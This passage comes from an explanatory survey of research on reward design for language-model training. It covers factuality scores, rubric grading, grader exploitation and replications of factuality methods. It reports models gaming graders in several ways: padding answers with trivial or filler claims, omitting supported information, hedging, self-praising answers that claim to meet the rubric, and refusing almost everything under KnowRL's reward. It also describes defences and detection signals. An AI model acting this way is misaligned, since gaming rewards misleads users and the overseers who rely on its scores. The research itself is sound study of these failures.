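|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary answers | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

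Without the filter, GPT-2's biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones, even though they contained almost no information. GPT-2 scored poorly with repetition, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact before repeating it can help. In another test, the researchers made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

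Core runs between the step that extracts claims and the step that checks them. It removes redundancy by letting the grader count only one of two claims when one entails the other. A biography that gives a person's exact date of birth, then the month, then the year therefore gets credit for one claim instead of three.

Core decides which claims to keep by giving each a weight based on how surprising it is. The researchers first list statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A small model estimates how probable each extracted claim is given those statements, and the weight is the negative logarithm of that probability. Core drops claims that follow from the list. A program then finds the set of claims that has the greatest total weight without any claim entailing another.

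The weights also discourage a model from listing every possibility. Suppose an answer says that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the extraction step produces that claim along with "it landed heads" and "it landed tails". One of the last two must be true, so ordinary precision can give partial credit to an absurd answer. Core can keep only the combined claim, which is false, so the answer scores zero.

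However, the weights affect only which claims the grader checks, and every claim it checks counts equally. "She was born in the twentieth century" doesn't follow from "she is a person", so it can pass the filter and earn the same credit as an exact date. Core removes empty and duplicate claims, but the incentive in the birth-date example largely remains. On its own, Core also doesn't remove accurate claims about another subject, although the researchers can add a relevance check to the weights.

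### Answers that shrank during training

The clearest evidence that models learn to say less comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of short questions, long questions with a source text and long questions without one. The reward for a long answer was

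reward = (1 if every claim is supported, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × formatting penalty − 0.2 × thinness penalty

The thinness penalty is 0 for a rich and comprehensive answer, 0.5 for one with some extra detail, and 1 for one that only answers the question. The researchers included it to prevent bare answers. They left out the usual penalty for drifting from the base model.

The thinness penalty is too small to do this except in models that are already very accurate. A bare answer loses 0.2, so a rich one is better only if it is at most 20 percentage points less likely to be free of errors. By the calculation in the section on pass-or-fail marks, going from 5 claims to 20 lowers that likelihood by about 40 points if each claim is 95% likely to be true, so the bare answer earns more. If each claim is 99% likely to be true, the drop is only about 13 points, and the rich answer earns more.

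In the results below, the last column multiplies the number of claims by the share that were supported:

| Model | Questions | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | With a source text | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| | Biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| | LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
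| Qwen3-4B | With a source text | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| | Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| | LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

Answers became shorter in every case, but not always because the model was being evasive. After training, Qwen's biographies had half as many claims but more true ones, as an honest model with limited knowledge should produce. It also openly declined about 30% of the biography questions. But when the model was given a source text, more than 80% of its claims were already supported before training, and training removed nearly half of those supported claims. Limited knowledge can't explain that omission, because the information was in the text.

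Wang and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that arose in training. A model can learn to withhold an answer much faster than it can learn to get one right, which helps explain the behavior. On short questions, MiMo's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps while its correct answers hardly increased, and accuracy began to climb only later.

The researchers tried two other ways to preserve detail. In the first, a judge model compared each answer with one from the untrained model and rewarded the more informative one. This failed to raise the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors, even though they had told it to ignore accuracy. In the second, the reward rose with the number of claims relative to the untrained model's answer, and this count rewarded guesses as much as facts.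 This produced longer answers, but they were the least accurate of those compared on all three sets of long questions.

### "Red or blue" in image captions

"X or Y" is true whenever either part is true, so it is at least as probable as X or Y alone. If a model can't tell whether an awning is red or blue, "a red or blue awning" is safer than naming one color. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) studies this kind of vagueness in long image captions, where the image supplies the evidence.

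The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary grader that scored each caption from 0 to 10. The model soon learned to write short, cautious captions that invented fewer details but left out more of what was visible. When the grader received only the image and the caption, the model's F1 on the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

Their own reward compares each caption with a reference caption written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A grader lists the differences between the two, checks each against the image and records which caption is wrong. Leaving out a visible detail counts as an error, though a less serious one than inventing something. With D differences, the reward is

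reward = ½ − ½ × (weighted errors in the new caption − weighted errors in the reference) ÷ (D × largest weight)

If the grader finds no differences, the caption gets a fixed neutral reward rather than full marks, which would favour captions so short or vague that they contain nothing to dispute. With this reward, F1 on the number of objects rose to 49.8.

The weights given to minor, medium and major errors work like the penalty c in the birth-date example:

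| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | Invented details per caption | Missing details per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for serious errors increased, the model invented less and omitted more. The researchers chose the middle setting, but the figures don't establish that it is right for every use.

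They discourage hedging in two ways. The grader's instructions treat "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image clearly shows which is right, and accept it when the image is unclear. A program also counts hedging phrases and reduces the reward:

reward × e^(−0.1 × number of hedges above the allowance)

An answer is allowed one hedge for every 90 words. Going over by one hedge cuts the reward by about 10%, and going over by five cuts it by about 39%.

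The model used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words when trained without this second penalty, and 0.89 when trained with it. Invented details hardly changed (1.60 per caption without the penalty, 1.52 with it), so the model did not replace many of its hedges with wrong guesses. Nobody had instructed the models to hedge. But both hedging rates were measured after training, so they show that the penalty reduces hedging without showing how much of it the reward had caused.

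The phrase counter also can't distinguish evasion from honest doubt. It penalises uses of "probably" beyond the allowance even when a sign in the image is too blurred to read, and only the grader's instructions make an exception for this. It misses vague wording that uses none of the listed phrases, such as a caption that calls a taxi "a vehicle".

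## Whether better graders stop models from gaming rubrics

A model can game a rubric in more ways than it can game a count of hedging phrases, because a long rubric offers dozens of separate points to collect. Researchers disagree about whether the problem comes from the grader or the rubric. A stronger grader should solve it if graders are awarding points that answers haven't earned. But if rubrics leave out much of what makes an answer good, even a perfect grader will reward the wrong answers, and the reward itself has to change.

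### Measuring undeserved points

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested the two explanations separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. For each field, they did one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers against the same rubrics. The panel wasn't used in training, so the model couldn't learn its particular weaknesses.

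The weak grader was a realistic choice, since Gunjal and colleagues used it with the same small model in their main rubric experiments. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and the strong grader on 92.1%.

Such averages can hide a growing problem, because training reinforces whichever answers benefit from the grader's mistakes. The researchers therefore looked only at what the model had just learned. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

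exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the grader newly credits criteria worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the ones worth 5 and 3. The rate is then 8/20, or 40%. A criterion counts as exploited only if every panel model rejects it, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

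| Grader in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, about two thirds of the newly credited points were undeserved. The quality of the model's answers also fell, so the rising exploitation rate doesn't seem to mean only that the model had few real improvements left to make. The panel's average score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points when larger Qwen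 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, were trained with the weak grader.

The panel can also be wrong about whether a criterion is met. The researchers compared all five graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field, using an F1 score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The panel models scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong grader about 80, and the weak grader 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science. The strong grader is therefore about as good as the models that overruled it, and some of its 15–21% may be ordinary disagreement rather than exploitation. The weak grader scored only four to six points below the strong one, yet training against it went wrong, which shows that a small difference between graders can do a lot of damage.

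### Three kinds of grader error

The researchers collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the grader had been too lenient, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into three categories of about equal size.

One medical criterion asks an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The following invented statements show how each kind of error could earn the point:

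| The grader's error | Share of cases | Statement that wrongly earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy." |
| Accepts a related claim on the same topic | 29.4% | "The body makes more blood during pregnancy." |

The first statement leaves out the dilution. In the second, the grader supplies the missing explanation from its own knowledge. The third is on the right subject but doesn't make the required comparison.

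The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of both graders' errors, and those shares hardly changed during training. A stronger grader therefore makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. Rubric writers could probably reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria in two, but the second and third would remain.

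### When the rubric prefers a worse answer

To test the other explanation, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader to the base model's answers. The three panel models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but the base model's on 78.4% without it. Since the same three models made both judgments, weak grading can't explain the reversal.

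Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what went wrong:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics mostly reward completeness. In the sample the researchers classified, 90.2% of the weight is on "presence" criteria, which an answer meets by including something, and only 3.6% is on criteria that require the grader to check whether the answer is true. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share they met of "absence" criteria, which require an answer to avoid something, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

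Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of their claims that were incorrect did not rise. The judges' instructions base the correctness score on the number of errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1, so an answer that triples in length at the same error rate scores lower. Counting errors is a fair way to grade medical advice, since every false statement can do harm, but the fall in factual correctness doesn't show that the model became more careless about each claim.

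A stronger grader also reduced the decline in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The problem was also milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. On the 718 HealthBench questions where judges reached a clear majority both with and without the rubric, the judges without it preferred the base model 407 times and the trained model 311 times.

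### Answers that vouch for themselves

Models can also earn points by claiming that their answers are good. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model first imitated a larger model's answers and then trained against science rubrics, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. After 600 steps, the model mentioned the rubric or praised its answer's correctness, structure or length in 75.2% of its answers, according to a keyword search.

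One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, under an added constraint. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another model's answer that actually supplied formulas.

The researchers then had the same grader re-mark the flagged answers, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The average score over all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. This complicates the idea of a "stronger" grader, because the same grader could already discount these claims when instructed to.

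The habit probably came from the imitation stage. The larger model had been given the rubrics and instructed to maximise its score, so some of its answers may have emphasised how well they met the rubrics. In a different preparation, the smaller model wrote the text and the larger model supplied word-by-word probabilities. After the same reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of that smaller model's answers were flagged, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers used the stricter instruction only to test models. Training with it might just have pushed the first model towards another trick. When they removed the instruction to maximise the score from the imitation stage, a model learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

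### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases of their own by training Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with one chosen feature. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the model began to sacrifice rubric score for the bonus.

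| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which gaming began | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Blessings and kind wishes | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise left the model below the 42.8 it scored before training. The other two biases cancelled most of the benefit of training. When the researchers repeated the experiment with instruction-following tasks, self-praise also took longest to appear and did the most damage.

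The researchers explain the timing using the first 60 steps. Blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, but self-praise was more common in bad ones, so the ordinary rubric score initially discouraged self-praise. A feature that tends to appear in good answers becomes more common as those answers do, so the model finds the bonus sooner. Six runs are few, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

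The model didn't game the grader in two of the eight settings, one with a bonus for blessings in instruction-following and the other with a bonus for a fixed format on HealthBench. This is probably because it almost never produced the rewarded feature in either setting. A grader's weakness can therefore stay harmless for a long time, so a short training run that goes well doesn't prove that the grader is sound.

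If gaming begins at a particular point in training, developers could stop there. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for that point without seeing the separate scores. Its estimate was within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other. All six runs contained gaming, so they can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

The Scale AI team proposes a signal that needs no outside grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the signal can detect only the grader's failings, not the rubric's, because it measures progress towards the rubric.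 With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, although judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the base model.

### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric harder to game without changing its text or the grader. At each step, a program removes a random share of the criteria from the reward. All the answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

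The method targets generic criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many questions. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can earn that point everywhere, whatever the summary contains. When half of the criteria are dropped at random, the trick earns the point only about half the time, but on average everything else in the rubric is also rewarded about half as often. The researchers show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this dropout leaves the expected ranking of the answers unchanged and only adds noise. The noise is greatest for answers whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as a proven mechanism.

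They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, mark answers to separate test questions. The table gives Claude's scores:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
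| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best medical score and raised the best science score by about two points. It mainly slowed the later decline. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. With dropout, the weaker grader also credited fewer criteria that Claude rejected, 29.5% of the total instead of 37.3%. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but recognising the peak requires the expensive judge or one of the signals described above.

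A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, independent dropout removes both 25% of the time, while removing them as a pair drops both 50% of the time. The researchers report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained twice on medicine with half of the criteria removed. It scored 26.2% in the first run, three points above the 23.2% it scored without dropout, but 23.1% in the second, which is no gain. The 2.8-point gain for Block Dropout comes from comparing the second runs of the two methods, and in the first runs Block Dropout did 1.1 points worse. The seven-point gain in science is harder to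 attribute to chance.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. The medical score for steps 400–600 fell to 27.0%, slightly below the score from ordinary training. Shao and colleagues use a similar rule to choose which new criteria to keep. The model learns most from criteria on which answers differ, but it may also be learning to game them.

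### Adding precision to the rubric

Dropout still rewards only what the rubric lists. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, argue that an ordinary rubric score is a form of recall and needs a measure of precision beside it. Their reward, called FORK, works as follows:

1. The grader marks the rubric in the usual way, and the resulting score counts as recall.
2. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
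3. Each criterion that the answer meets has one credit, which it shares equally among the sentences that help to meet it. A sentence can collect credit from several criteria.
4. The grader sets a threshold for this answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold. The published instructions also have the grader reject sentences that repeat an earlier one.
5. The grader separately labels each sentence as factually correct or not. A sentence with any error fails.
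6. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The reward combines the two measures:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, this is the ordinary F1, and a larger β gives more weight to recall.

The chest-pain rubric from the section on grading by a list of criteria has four positive criteria, worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points. Suppose a five-sentence answer meets them all. It says to call emergency services, tells the person to rest, names breathlessness as a warning sign, names spreading pain as another, and explains that a heart attack is one of several possible causes. The two warning-sign sentences share one criterion, so each gets half a credit, while the other three each get a full credit. With a threshold of 0.5, all five sentences count as necessary.

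| Answer | Recall | Precision | Plain rubric reward | FORK, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five sentences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus "a normal pulse rules out a heart attack" | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| The same six, plus four true but unneeded sentences | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Only the sentences on emergency services and rest | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The plain reward gives the first three answers the same score, while FORK ranks the padded one below the short one. But FORK deducts only 0.09 for the dangerous false claim about the pulse, the same as for a harmless irrelevant sentence, and the answer containing that claim still scores higher than the short, safe one. A pass-or-fail mark for the whole answer would fail that answer if the grader noticed the error.

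### How FORK compared with other fixes

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the grader. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's answers with the base model's, without using a rubric. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-5.4 chose the trained and base models' answers equally often.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Characters per answer | Win rate, RubricHub-Medical | Win rate, HealthBench |
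|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Plain rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Comparison with the base model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
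| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

In their abstract, Ryu and colleagues report win rates of 68.0% on RubricHub-Medical, up from 10.6%, and 74.1% on HealthBench, up from 22.1%. They attribute the lower figures to the original reward, but those figures come from Rezaei and colleagues' method of adding criteria during training, and the plain rubric did even worse.

The model trained on the plain rubric gave extremely long answers. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it gave a reasonable reply and signed off with "Stay well!" It then added a note, signed off again, and restarted the answer under headings such as "Detailed Information" until it ran out of space.

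Ryu and colleagues' results are also evidence against relying on the grader alone. In their tests, their grader's scores on rubric criteria correlated more strongly with those of leading models than GPT-OSS-120B's did (0.72 compared with 0.61). Yet training with the plain rubric produced longer answers than in the Scale AI experiment, which used GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and judges preferred them even less often. The two studies also differed in other training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

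The Scale AI team had suggested changing the weights of criteria or adding negative ones, but the two simplest versions of this barely helped. One version added two general criteria, which required every part of the answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. These add only two marks to a rubric that often has 30, so a model can presumably fail both and make up the marks elsewhere. The other version gave more weight to the absence criteria, but the grader still had to judge the whole answer at once. FORK checks sentences separately, so every additional bad sentence lowers the reward.

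The comparison reward gives 1 if the grader prefers the new answer to the base model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. It comes much closer to FORK, with win rates within three points. FORK has a clearer advantage in how much of the rubric its answers cover, 32.5% compared with 27.5%. With β at 1.25, FORK matches the plain rubric's recall of 35.8% with nearly twice the precision.

In science, FORK with β at 1.25 raised the win rate from 38.6% with the plain rubric to 61.5%. On ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but recall fell from 64.4% to 58.9%.

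FORK prevented most of the drop in factual correctness but did not raise it above the starting model's level. GPT-5.4 rated the medical answers 3.77 out of 7 for factual correctness after plain rubric training, 4.81 after FORK and 4.90 before any training. The higher win rate came from better completeness and safety. The grader also assigns FORK's correctness labels from memory, without a search, so the reward can't correct an error that the grader shares with the model.

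### How much depends on the judge

FORK rewards necessary, correct sentences, and the judge that produced its win rates has instructions to reward much the same things. Ryu and colleagues took those instructions from the Scale AI study. They ask the judge to count false claims, and state that a list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with a prompt from Rezaei and colleagues, which changed the results dramatically. The two middle rows are versions of FORK that replace its necessity and correctness tests with criteria written for each question:

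| Reward | Win rate with the Scale AI prompt | Win rate with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the base model's answer | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| FORK with criteria written before training | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| FORK with criteria written during training | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 68.0% | 84.8% |

On the same medical questions, the same model trained with criteria written beforehand loses to the base model four times out of five with one prompt and wins nearly nine times out of ten with the second. FORK does well with both, which supports Ryu and colleagues' claim that it is robust. But the 78.4% preference for the base model in the Scale AI study came from the stricter prompt alone. A more lenient prompt might have shown a much smaller conflict between the rubric and overall quality. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how the plain rubric fared with the second prompt.

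Human judges could settle which prompt is closer to the truth, but this research has used them little. The experts in the Scale AI study marked individual criteria on answers by older GPT-4 models. Five of the researchers who planted biases in a grader labelled 120 answers for visible shortcuts, not for quality. None of these studies reports doctors or scientists comparing a trained model's answers with the base model's, without a rubric and without knowing which was which. Until someone does, the evidence that rubric training makes answers worse overall, and that FORK repairs them, depends on judgments by other language models.

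## Whether higher scores mean more truthful answers

A model can get better at what its grader measures while its answers become less truthful. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) found that models trained to reason through problems made more factual errors on all three tests than similar models without this training. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in long answers, where the share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They suggest that training had rewarded mathematics and code but not factual accuracy.

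Factuality rewards are meant to correct this, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the people who designed them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five such methods to see whether they could reproduce the published gains.

### Five methods rebuilt

The five methods had never faced a common test. Each had its own base models, training data, grader and measure of success.

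| Method | Training procedure | What earns a higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | A larger share of supported claims |
| FactAlign | KTO, which labels single answers good or bad | A high F1@100, and sentences whose claims have support |
| KnowRL | GRPO | A correct answer (+2) or a refusal (+1) instead of a wrong answer (−1), plus correct format and supported reasoning |
| FactGRPO | A variant of GRPO | Smoothed precision, and beating a reference answer |
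| FAITH | PPO, an older relative of GRPO | A correct answer, or a refusal when the model doesn't know |

Lin and colleagues developed FLAME, and FactGRPO is a new name for Chen and colleagues' method. *FactAlign* adds labels for individual sentences to a procedure that normally labels whole answers. *KnowRL* (2025) also checks the facts in the model's reasoning. *FAITH* (2026) uses repeated answers to estimate whether the model has the relevant knowledge, then adds that estimate to the prompt.

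Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each experiment in its original setting, using any released code, data and models. They could not fully reproduce the results of any method.

FLAME came closest. Its biographies reached a FActScore of 54.2, above the published 47.9, but a judge model chose its answers over those of an ordinarily trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with a published 51.2%. Most of FLAME's factuality gain over ordinary preference training came from avoiding the drop that such training caused. A model fine-tuned on example answers scored 53.9, ordinary preference training lowered this to 51.6, and FLAME scored 54.2.

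On 190 LongFact questions, FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its base model. But when the researchers retrained a smaller model without part of the original data mixture, its F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, whereas the original experiment had reported a gain of 24.8. FactGRPO raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the number of supported claims fell. FAITH's reinforcement learning raised precision by 0.33 points on average, compared with 1.20 for the same version in the original paper.

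KnowRL's published gain on SimpleQA did reappear, but it doesn't mean what it seems to mean. The score counts only the questions that the model attempts:

| 500 SimpleQA questions | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before KnowRL | 51 | 9 | 440 | 2.0% |
| Released KnowRL model | 465 | 2 | 33 | 5.7% |

The score nearly tripled while correct answers fell from nine to two. But wrong answers fell by more than 90%, which is a gain in honesty for a model that could answer almost none of the questions correctly. The published measure does not show the loss of correct answers or the much larger drop in wrong ones.

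The reward explains the refusals, because a correct answer earns 2, a wrong answer −1, and a refusal 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so refusing is better whenever p is below two thirds. In four of five training runs, the model ended up refusing 97–100% of its training questions. It kept answering only in the run that combined the paper's lower learning rate with a preliminary round of fine-tuning.

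### The common test

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results with the base model. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and the 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore checked nearly 500 biographies and about 250 answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for facts. In the table, wrong answers are those that were neither right nor declined, and the last column counts only claims relevant to the request, with K set to 20.

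| Training | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | TruthfulQA, right | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, precision | Biographies, relevant F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
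| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the base model were statistically significant. FAITH had higher precision on biographies when irrelevant claims were excluded, but its biographies averaged about three words and 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO improved relevant F1@K by 0.017.

The changes for the worse were larger. The FactGRPO model answered many SimpleQA questions that the base model had declined, and its wrong answers more than tripled. The FAITH model declined nothing. Both methods start with fine-tuning on example answers, and the damage occurred during that stage, before the reward had any influence. After fine-tuning alone, the FactGRPO model declined only 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and answered 23.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. For every method with such a stage, the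 later training changed accuracy by less than one point and long-form precision by less than three. The comparison is therefore poor evidence of whether these rewards help or harm.

### What the rewards encouraged

The reward formulas show more clearly than the results what each method teaches a model to do.

FactAlign encourages longer answers. As with the F1 of a list, adding a claim raises the expected F1@100 if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the released model's base, with about 30 supported claims out of 46, that threshold is 21%, so adding a claim that is probably false can still raise the expected score. The sentence-level labels counteract this incentive, which may be why the released model made fewer unsupported claims.

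FAITH shortens answers, mainly because its example answers are short. They come from question-answering collections, and fine-tuning on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. The reward model does nothing to restore length, since it accepts an answer that is only part of the reference answer. FAITH is also supposed to teach the model to refuse when appropriate. In the original setting, the method classed 17% to 56% of questions as unknown to the model, depending on the test set, but the model answered almost all of them.

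KnowRL gives almost no useful signal on open-ended requests. Part of its reward depends on tags that the model never produced for these requests, and another part looks up Wikipedia articles by title, but open-ended requests don't supply a title. The model's biographies became longer and less precise.

FactGRPO rewards filler claims, which are supported but don't address the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model replied that it had no information on him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer earned 0.93 for smoothed precision, where the maximum is just below 1. An answer to a request about Rangi Te Kanawa was mostly about the singer Kiri Te Kanawa, but it earned 0.67. Beating the reference answer adds at most 0.1, so relevance can't outweigh such scores.

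The models admitted what they didn't know, so these answers are not dishonest. But the reward encourages the padding, because a plain "I don't know" contains no claims and so gets no reward. A model that knows nothing about Suarez gets a higher reward if it admits this and then adds facts about gardening.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and report that 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained filler, but the share was 36–46% for every method that answered at length. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims per biography for the base model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. The reward clearly rises with filler, but Llama already tended to pad its answers, and these runs don't show that training taught it to do so more.

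The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave the base model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both gave FLAME's answers the higher scores, although FLAME was not significantly more accurate in any of the four tests. If these rewards all measured truthfulness, they should agree much more closely.

### How far the negative result reaches

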